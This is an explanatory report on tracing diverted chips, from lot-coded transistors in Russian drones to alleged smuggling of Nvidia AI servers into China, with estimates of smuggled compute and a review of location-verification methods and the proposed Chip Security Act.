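Tests for fakes would help an investigation into diversion because counterfeiters often change the date code, so an old chip with a false date could look like proof of a sale made after sanctions. Infineon's doubtful transistor was marked June 2025, but if someone had remarked it, it could have left the factory years earlier. Investigators can place more weight on a recent date when the maker confirms it from production records. Infineon told the Kyiv Independent that it had too little information to do this for two other transistors, which HUR had dated to 2023 and 2024.

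### From a part back to a buyer

Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts from the three countries' weapons. Its report with Hayes doesn't state how many led to a named buyer. The cases it describes tend to end at a distributor or wholesaler in China or Hong Kong.

In one of the more complete traces, CAR found two electronic components from the same European company in North Korean ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine in 2024. The company made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and legally exported both types in several consignments to a distributor in Hong Kong. For the missile documented in March 2024, the listed customers were three wholesalers in China. One had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009. Another was also a customer for the components found in September 2024.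 CAR could not document how the components got from a wholesaler to the North Korean factory.

The best-documented recent trace of a part in a Russian drone ends at a Chinese company. The Austrian company ams-OSRAM told reporters that it had delivered a sensor found in a Geran-2 to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024. The sensor then went to a Chinese company that ams-OSRAM considered the end user, under a contract that prohibited military use. According to the Kyiv Independent, leaked Russian customs records showed no ams-OSRAM shipments after early 2024. The reporters concluded that the sensor had more likely entered Russia inside a Chinese-made servo drive, the motor unit in which investigators found it. A Bosch spark plug apparently entered Russia inside a Chinese engine. Even a complete sales record for either part would have shown only its delivery to a company in China that built it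 into another product.

Other traces rely on trade data rather than following the recovered item itself. *OCCRP investigation finds hundreds of sanctioned EU parts in Geran-2*, in the Ukrainian trade magazine Kompyuternoye Obozreniye, summarises work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and its partners, who identified 178 intermediary companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong. Parts from the Swiss company u-blox, for example, reached Russia through China's Yusha Group. This shows one route for the brand's parts, but the u-blox receiver in a particular drone could have come by another.

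Sources disagree about the main route by which German transistors reach Russia. HUR told Oshuev and Berdnyk that it assumes Russia usually orders them in Germany through dummy companies. Viktor Winkler, a German sanctions lawyer, also suspected direct sales. The customs records point to wholesalers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey, though the records would be wrong wherever a smuggler lied about the origin or the goods. If each transistor had its own number and its maker recorded the first buyer, a few dozen recovered transistors might show which account is right.

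Makers also suggest that the parts were removed from civilian products. The connector maker Harting told reporters that this makes its products extremely hard to trace, according to The Insider, and u-blox mentioned the possibility to Kyiv Post. In 2022 the US commerce secretary claimed that Russia was stripping refrigerators and dishwashers for missile parts, but CAR reports that nobody has found direct evidence of this. It seems especially unlikely for the parts dated 2026, which would have had to be built into an appliance, sold, removed and installed in a drone within a few months, even though wholesalers offered the same chips new.

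### Why a lot code is a weak lead

Makers of cheap parts usually mark them with a lot number rather than a unique serial number. Suppose a factory sells one lot of 60,000 transistors to four distributors, and each distributor resells its share to 50 customers. If a transistor from that lot is found in a drone, any of up to 200 customers could have bought it. If another drone contains a part from a second lot, investigators can look for a customer that bought from both lots. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) used this method when it found one wholesaler linked to missiles recovered months apart. The same method can narrow down who imported a diverted whisky bottle.

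But the comparison works only if each distributor recorded which customer received which lot and agrees to share those records. A lot may also pass through several more traders before someone diverts part of it. A European maker of a relay found in a North Korean missile told CAR that it produced the parts in bulk without serial numbers, sold them through several distributors and could not control later sales, including online sales. Many makers also pointed out that the parts had needed no export licence when they sold them, so nobody had a legal reason to track them.

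Russia needs few chips by the industry's standards. Each Geran uses 8 to 12 German transistors, according to HUR figures that Oshuev and Berdnyk report. HUR's deputy head, Vadym Skibitskyi, told the Ukrainian public broadcaster Suspilne in August 2025 that Russia aimed to build 40,000 Geran-2s a year, which would take up to 480,000 transistors. Even if Infineon supplied them all, they would make up only about one in every 60,000 of the roughly 30 billion chips it makes a year. One online merchant offered up to 45 of the transistors at a time, which is enough for three to five drones but too few for a sales department to notice.

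Numbering each part individually would give investigators a better lead, but the cost would be hard to justify for items this cheap. Even one extra cent per chip would cost Infineon $300 million a year. In 2020 Wood studied adding location tracking, with final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms. He told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, and Infineon decided against it. The transistors in Geran drones also have little room for a longer code, since they are so small that their batch numbers are legible only under a microscope.

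CAR has made progress by looking for patterns across many parts. Its requests covered hundreds of supply chains, many of which led to the same handful of large distributors. Governments can inspect a few distributors more easily than they can follow billions of chips. The G7 countries and the EU also publish a list of the 50 customs categories most at risk of diversion, which exporters should treat with special care. These categories covered more than 90 percent of the components in CAR's sample. Hayes cautions that many of these goods come from countries that do not take part, and that it was too early in 2025 to judge the list's effect.

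Some parts recovered from Russian weapons have individual serial numbers, and by July 2026 Ukraine had given hundreds of these to partner governments. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions, said that joint work with police and manufacturers had made one Dutch company's parts disappear from Shaheds. He didn't say whether serial numbers were responsible, and drone makers may also have switched suppliers. HUR told DW that up to 60 percent of the components in some Shaheds now came from China, and that American parts had once made up as much as 80 percent.

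### What changes with accelerators

AI accelerators are much better suited to tracing than ordinary chips. Makers sell millions of them rather than billions, each already has its own serial number, and one can cost tens of thousands of dollars. At that price, an extra $3 per chip, which would ruin the market for a $2 microcontroller, would hardly matter, and neither would the work of recording each buyer. A trader who wants a large cluster must also obtain thousands of accelerators, which are harder to hide among ordinary orders than a packet of transistors.

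An individual number identifies a part's buyer only if someone recorded the buyer's name. Ukrainian intelligence recovered eight individually numbered SIM cards from Russian drones launched in 2025. Reporters identified the brand as Pildyk, and its owner, the Lithuanian operator Tele2 Lietuva, confirmed to the Kyiv Independent that the cards had been bought and activated in 2024. Lithuania did not require buyers of prepaid cards to show identification until 1 January 2025, so the operator could only say that it suspected specialised resale groups. It has since limited how many cards one person can buy and disabled activation abroad.

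Chips in weapons are also easier to find than accelerators would be, because Russia fires them into Ukraine inside drones and missiles, which fall where investigators can collect them. CAR sees only a portion of this wreckage, but it has still recorded thousands of parts without access to a single Russian factory. An accelerator can run for years in a locked building where investigators never get to read its serial number.

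## Nvidia servers diverted to China

Since October 2022 exporters have needed an American licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks AI computing. In April 2025 the department added the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it lifted that restriction in July. The rules also cover re-exports, so a Malaysian company that buys a server lawfully still needs a licence to send it to China and cannot use exhaustion as a defence. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send high-end accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists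 Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

Nvidia often does not deal directly with the final user. Companies such as Super Micro and Gigabyte build its chips into servers, which may pass through several traders before anyone installs them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the leak to China was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

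### Replicas in the warehouse

In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of an American server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The prosecutors' announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, does not name the maker, which is widely believed to be Super Micro. The company is not a defendant.

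Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers using false documents that named it as the end user. After delivery, Company-1 had the servers repackaged and sent to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. The announcement gives a value for only some of the servers sent to China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. A passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI alleges that most of the servers went to China and that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many. British cigarette exports to Andorra were also too large to be plausible.

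The server maker audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had prepared by placing thousands of non-working replicas where the servers were supposed to be. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas, with serial labels attached, for a Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the inspection to December 2025. Prosecutors have surveillance pictures that they say show Sun and another broker preparing the replicas.

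Counterfeiters normally send the fakes to customers. If the allegations are true, the customers in China received genuine servers, and the fakes were in the warehouse where Company-1 had declared the genuine ones to be. An authenticity check would therefore have exposed the scheme at the warehouse but not in China.

Inspectors would have had to test the servers as well as read their labels. Suppose a firm declares 1,000 servers and an inspector finds 1,000 boxes, each with a serial number from the maker's sales list. The count would match even if every box contained a replica, because labels can be moved from the real servers to the replicas. The inspector would discover this by opening one box and trying to start the machine. Smugglers could make detection harder by mixing 300 replicas with 700 working servers, but an inspector who tested ten at random would still have about a 97 percent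 chance of picking at least one replica. The inspector has to choose the boxes, and needs electricity and enough technical knowledge to tell a working server from a convincing replica.

According to the prosecutors' dates, the $510 million worth of servers had left by mid-May, about three months before the audit. By testing the machines in August, auditors could have stopped later orders, but they could not have brought those servers back.

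The scheme also allegedly involved people on both sides of the sale, including a member of the seller's board, so Company-1's confirmation of delivery could not have been trusted. The maker's compliance staff had to judge paperwork that their colleagues had allegedly helped falsify. Separate control of the records would have helped, as it does with cigarettes, but an outside body would still have needed to look inside the boxes.

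Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

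Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, the country's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

### Megaspeed and the 50,000 missing GPUs

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg compared the hardware that Megaspeed had imported by November 2025 with what Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. Epoch AI quotes the figures, which count graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells as accelerators):

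136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unaccounted for

The gap was enough to raise suspicion, even without anyone finding a counterfeit or a chip in China. If Nvidia had tested all 86,000 GPUs and found them genuine, the gap would have been the same size.

But a gap in the count is weaker evidence than a chip found in the wrong country. The 136,000 is a minimum, and the 86,000 is approximate because Bloomberg reported servers and racks "equivalent to" that many GPUs. Some of the hardware could have been in transit, at a site Nvidia had not visited, or lawfully resold. Huang told senators that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. The gap between world cigarette exports and imports had similar problems, but Megaspeed was one company with a limited number of sites, so it could have shown inspectors the missing machines.

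According to Huang, Megaspeed did not let Nvidia do a full check. "They didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he testified, and he said this led Nvidia's general counsel to put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the listing came in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. That request may also have influenced the decision.

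Nvidia's public position has changed since then. In November 2025, five months after the listing, Huang said in an interview that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In his testimony, he said he had learned of the listing only "sometime later". By the December 2026 hearing, he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but still not that Megaspeed had done so (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he promises further investigation and mentions new tracking software. Congress is considering tighter controls in the Chip Security Act.

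Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, saying that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026 (background in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies American technology and are likely to be refused one. The listing reflects the department's view of the risk and requires less proof than a criminal conviction. In late November the Justice Department had a criminal investigation open but had not charged Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

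Even a complete count of the chips would show little about who was using them. NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba. US rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power abroad, though they restrict some uses and users. A company in China could therefore lawfully rent a GPU in a Malaysian data centre even if it couldn't lawfully have imported that GPU, and an inspector would record the GPU as present.

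### A serial number in a loan filing

Unlike Megaspeed's missing GPUs, a rack of servers in Shanghai was discovered through its serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries a Bloomberg investigation, published on 27 November 2026, into a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. (Alice Huang founded Megaspeed and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive.) A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from a Shanghai bank and offered the rack as collateral, and the bank's filings gave its serial number.

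Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and the model as a GB300 NVL72. This two-metre rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang had once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

Gigabyte refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack, citing company policy. Three days later, it said at a press conference that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to the Reuters report *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, published in The Straits Times.

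Gigabyte's sales record quickly linked this number to a single buyer, whereas a lot code on a transistor from a Russian drone can leave investigators with hundreds of possible buyers. The match also gave Gigabyte a reason to reconsider its later shipments to the same customer, which it believed had been small. Gigabyte said it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement.

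But the record ends with that customer. The Malaysian company might have sent the rack to Shanghai itself or sold it to a trader who did. The rack might even have been stolen. Gigabyte required written assurances against diversion, but these don't show what happened after delivery.

The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai is also limited because it comes from documents. Someone could copy a serial number into a loan application, just as they could put a false label on a replica. The account is still plausible, because a bank that lends against a rack has a reason to check that it exists, and Gigabyte confirmed that it had sold equipment with the reported numbers. An inspector could confirm the rack's location by reading the serial number from the working machine.

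Bloomberg could learn much less when the documents left out serial numbers. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. The model names indicated that Gigabyte made them, but the filing did not distinguish between servers of the same model, so Bloomberg could not look up their sale.

Kezhan also appears in a customs record for an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The record describes the goods as "storage chassis" but lists a product code for computing servers and a price of $264,108 each, which implies about 42 units. That price is far too high for a chassis but normal for a server with restricted chips. The mismatch is suspicious, but it doesn't prove what the shipment contained.

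Shuoyao disclosed its rack's serial number because it needed a loan, and a lender wants to know which rack it can seize if the borrower defaults. There may be more of these records for expensive accelerators than for whisky or cigarettes, because companies borrow against accelerators, insure them and claim on their warranties. Reuters found up to $270 million worth of AI equipment in Chinese central bank records of financing by companies linked to Alice Huang, much of it listed at the same data centre. Companies will presumably try to disclose less after this reporting, and a buyer who pays cash may never have to disclose anything.

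The connection to Megaspeed remains uncertain. Bloomberg reported significant overlap between Shuoyao and Megaspeed, while Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the two have "ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the hardware, and Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. However, Reuters reviewed shipping records that list a Gigabyte unit among the suppliers of Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026. If that hardware kept arriving after June 2025, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not cut off Megaspeed's supply.

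### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's.

H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, which Epoch AI bases on how many 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second. Its figures imply that one B200, a Blackwell chip, equals about 2.5 H100s, and an older A100 about a third of one. The corresponding estimate is 466,000 physical chips. That count is more useful to an inspector looking for missing hardware than to someone assessing what China could train with it, who would use H100-equivalents.

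One of the study's two methods estimates how many chips left the legal supply chain by adding up 12 cases from indictments and investigative reporting. The cases range from a college student with six A100s to the Super Micro case, and together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of that capacity, so the total depends heavily on an unfinished prosecution and a company that denies diverting anything.

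Epoch AI then reduces the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, and scales it up for smuggling that nobody detected. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of diverted capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that three-quarters of the Super Micro capacity, half of Megaspeed's missing capacity and all of the rest reached China. That makes about 191,000 H100-equivalents. A further 20 percent reduction for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000, and the total then depends on the detection rate:

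- 153,000 ÷ 0.10 = about 1.5 million
- 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000
- 153,000 ÷ 0.80 = about 190,000

(The study's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.)

The assumed detection rate is based partly on the rates for tax evasion, around 25 percent, and corporate fraud, 33 percent. Epoch AI argues that detection should be higher than in some other illicit trades because one arrest can reveal a smuggler's earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but comparisons with other crimes can't establish whether the rate for AI servers is 15 percent or 50 percent. Large schemes may also be much easier to notice than small ones. If so, the known cases could already include most of the smuggled capacity, and dividing their total by 0.25 would give too high an estimate.

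The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Sellers need to attract customers, so journalists can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a range for annual sales per seller, which is 204 to 12,000 chips in most periods. It then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

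Combining the two methods gives a narrower range than either gives alone, partly because when the two are averaged, a high draw from one can offset a low draw from the other. The narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely independent. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates were lower but had overlapping ranges. Grunewald and Fist covered 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, extended their work to 2025. The table gives central estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

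| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

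Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled through 2025 is about 23 percent above ChinaTalk's. The gap widens to 47 percent for computing capacity because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models. The general agreement among the three estimates only modestly supports any of them, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

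Random inspections would be a better basis for estimating the detection rate than a comparison with tax evasion. If Nvidia and the server makers inspected a random sample of overseas customers, counting their machines and starting some of them up, they could estimate what share was missing, including from customers nobody had suspected. They would also have to include refusals in the results, because leaving out customers like Megaspeed would make the estimate too low.

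## Checking where exported AI chips are

An inspector can be in only one data centre at a time, and a server that is in Malaysia in June may be in China by July. Researchers and American lawmakers have therefore looked for ways to check exported chips remotely and more often, an approach called location verification. The most discussed method is to send a chip a message and time its reply. The reply identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be.

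### How a timed reply works

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an exchange between the chip and "landmark" servers at known locations. A typical exchange would go like this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature against the maker's record for that chip.
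4. The server measures how long the reply took and calculates how far away the chip could be.

The number has to be new each time, or the owner could record an old reply and play it back.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so the one-way trip took at most 5 milliseconds on average. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and 300 km in a vacuum:

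- in fibre, 5 × 200 = at most 1,000 km
- in a vacuum, 5 × 300 = at most 1,500 km

A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, because radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, and smugglers cannot buy a faster link.

The chip could be anywhere within that distance, including right next to the server. Cables follow indirect routes, busy network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is, so a timed reply can rule places out but is poor at pinpointing a chip. For example, Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen. If it takes 30 milliseconds, it could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection.

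Checking a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip was in China only if the chip's reply came back in less than a millisecond.

Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it has to be within range of all of them. Some methods also estimate the chip's distance from each server, using past measurements of how fast that server's connections usually are. This is more precise, but smugglers can exploit it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of dark fibre, private cable without the usual congestion and detours. A signal on it arrives sooner than the estimate assumes, so a distant chip seems near. This does not work against a limit based on the speed of light.

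Smugglers could also leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. But the computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would take at least 17 milliseconds. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case would also fail the check, because dummy servers have no key.

### Stolen keys and GPU fingerprints

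All this depends on the key staying inside the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then put the key on the small computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would sign correctly and on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

One proposal is to identify each GPU by accidental physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Memory-cell patterns can identify an ordinary chip on the same principle. A thief can copy a key quickly, but reproducing one GPU's differences on other hardware should be much harder.

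Tee and Happel report that their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in what they call small-scale tests. Even if a test covered 50 GPUs without a mistake, the true error rate could be nearly 6 percent, and a regulator checking 100,000 GPUs could get thousands of wrong answers. The regulator would also want to know whether a GPU keeps the same fingerprint after years of heavy use.

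### What else could confirm a location

Timed replies are coarse compared with the alternatives. The table uses figures from IAPS.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 m | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, and reception may fail indoors |
| Nearby networks, such as phone masts and wifi | 50 to 500 m in most cities | Relies on insecure public networks and typically needs an added antenna |
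| Timed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs a well-placed network of secure servers |

The two precise methods work well when the owner is honest, but a smuggler has every reason to lie to a regulator. For export control, the main question is whether a chip is in the wrong country. IAPS therefore separates finding a chip anywhere from the narrower task of showing that it isn't in a restricted country. It considered software for the narrower task worth adding as soon as possible, at a likely cost of under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also calls timed replies relatively imprecise, rates their feasibility as high and gives a timescale of two to four years.

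The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, compared a wider range of methods in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explained it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They reviewed five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
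- geolocation, which includes the three methods in the table

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. For example, a company asked to post a few chips for inspection could fetch just those few back from China, and a video of a warehouse could show replicas. A company could also enter false records in inventory software if it controls what goes into it.

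The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, physical inspections and timed replies. For each scenario, they calculated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

A simplified example shows the advantage of timed replies. Suppose 1,000 data centres hold exported chips, 20 of them have secretly sent some to China, and each inspection costs $10,000. With $1 million, inspectors could visit 100 sites and would on average reach two of the 20 that diverted chips. If IAPS is right about the cost, a regulator could use about the same money to send messages to chips at all 1,000 sites for several years.

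But the comparison depends on what counts as detection. The chips in China probably won't reply, so the regulator learns only that replies are missing from 20 sites. Visiting those sites costs another $200,000, and more if honest sites also miss replies. The scenarios are also all runs of the same model, so if it misjudges how smugglers would respond to the checks, varying the costs 10 million times won't correct the error. The result ranks two methods by cost and does not predict what share of smuggled chips either would catch.

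Feldgoise himself said that timed replies have serious limitations. He expected them to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but said it was unknowable how much smuggling they would deter. The study recommends adding physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. It also recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

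### What Nvidia's software reports, and to whom

Nvidia already has software that can help show where its chips are. It introduced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly to help data centre operators manage their equipment, and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data from the GPUs without changing how they work and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Fleet Intelligence can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is authentic.

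The customer's dashboard shows use, temperature, power consumption and faults, with the equipment grouped by physical location or cloud environment, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The article also cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the time a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers could indicate the country it was in. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not specified how it will check locations during official audits. The method matters because a response time is measured, whereas a location typed in by the operator is only the operator's claim.

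Participation was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia now required Southeast Asian cloud providers to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement covers some of these companies and is meant to verify their chips and locations for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. By then its software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, the same order of magnitude as the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported.

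Reports differ on how much Nvidia can see. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that Nvidia could see whether its chips appeared in regions where they were not permitted. But Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". These accounts would be consistent if the data sits on Nvidia's servers but the customer decides who may look at it. In that case, BIS would see the data when the customer presents it at an audit.

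Even with full access, Nvidia would not see a GPU that did not have the software installed. Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 GPUs, ships 300 to China and installs the software on the other 700. The dashboard shows 700 genuine GPUs in the right place. To discover the missing 300, someone has to compare the dashboard with a record of what the company bought. Nvidia may not have that record for chips sold through server makers and resellers. The requirement also does not cover a trading company that never claims to run a cloud.

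Jacobs had seen a neocloud's ability to refuse as the main weakness of the voluntary version. The new rule makes refusing harder, but how much harder is unclear. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks on exported AI chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*) by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Huizenga proposed attaching a detailed version to a larger House bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

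That version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or another that the department names. The department could accept several kinds of proof:

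- regular audits or stock counts at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American-based company, its subsidiary or another firm the department trusts that all the chips are accounted for, if an American-based company keeps secure control of them throughout
- timed replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted

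The second option would suit large American cloud companies that run their own data centres abroad. It also relies the most on trust, and a board member's alleged involvement in the Super Micro scheme is a reason to check such statements from time to time.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply that information. Commercial tracing systems usually lack such a record beyond the first sale. The text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, physical changes to hardware or anything else that could hinder a chip's performance, and its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

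The Senate's defence bill already contained the Act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package. They also said that the Act and two related bills had changed little. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If the Act becomes law that month with the June deadlines intact, the final rule will be due in December 2027.

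### The arguments over tracking

Supporters want location checks because the government loses track of chips after export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where they end up (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Location checks could also benefit honest buyers. IAPS argues that they could reduce the need for countrywide export bans or licence requirements, and the June text asks the Commerce Department to consider more flexible rules for chips with security mechanisms. A Malaysian cloud company might therefore accept regular checks in return for easier access to new chips.

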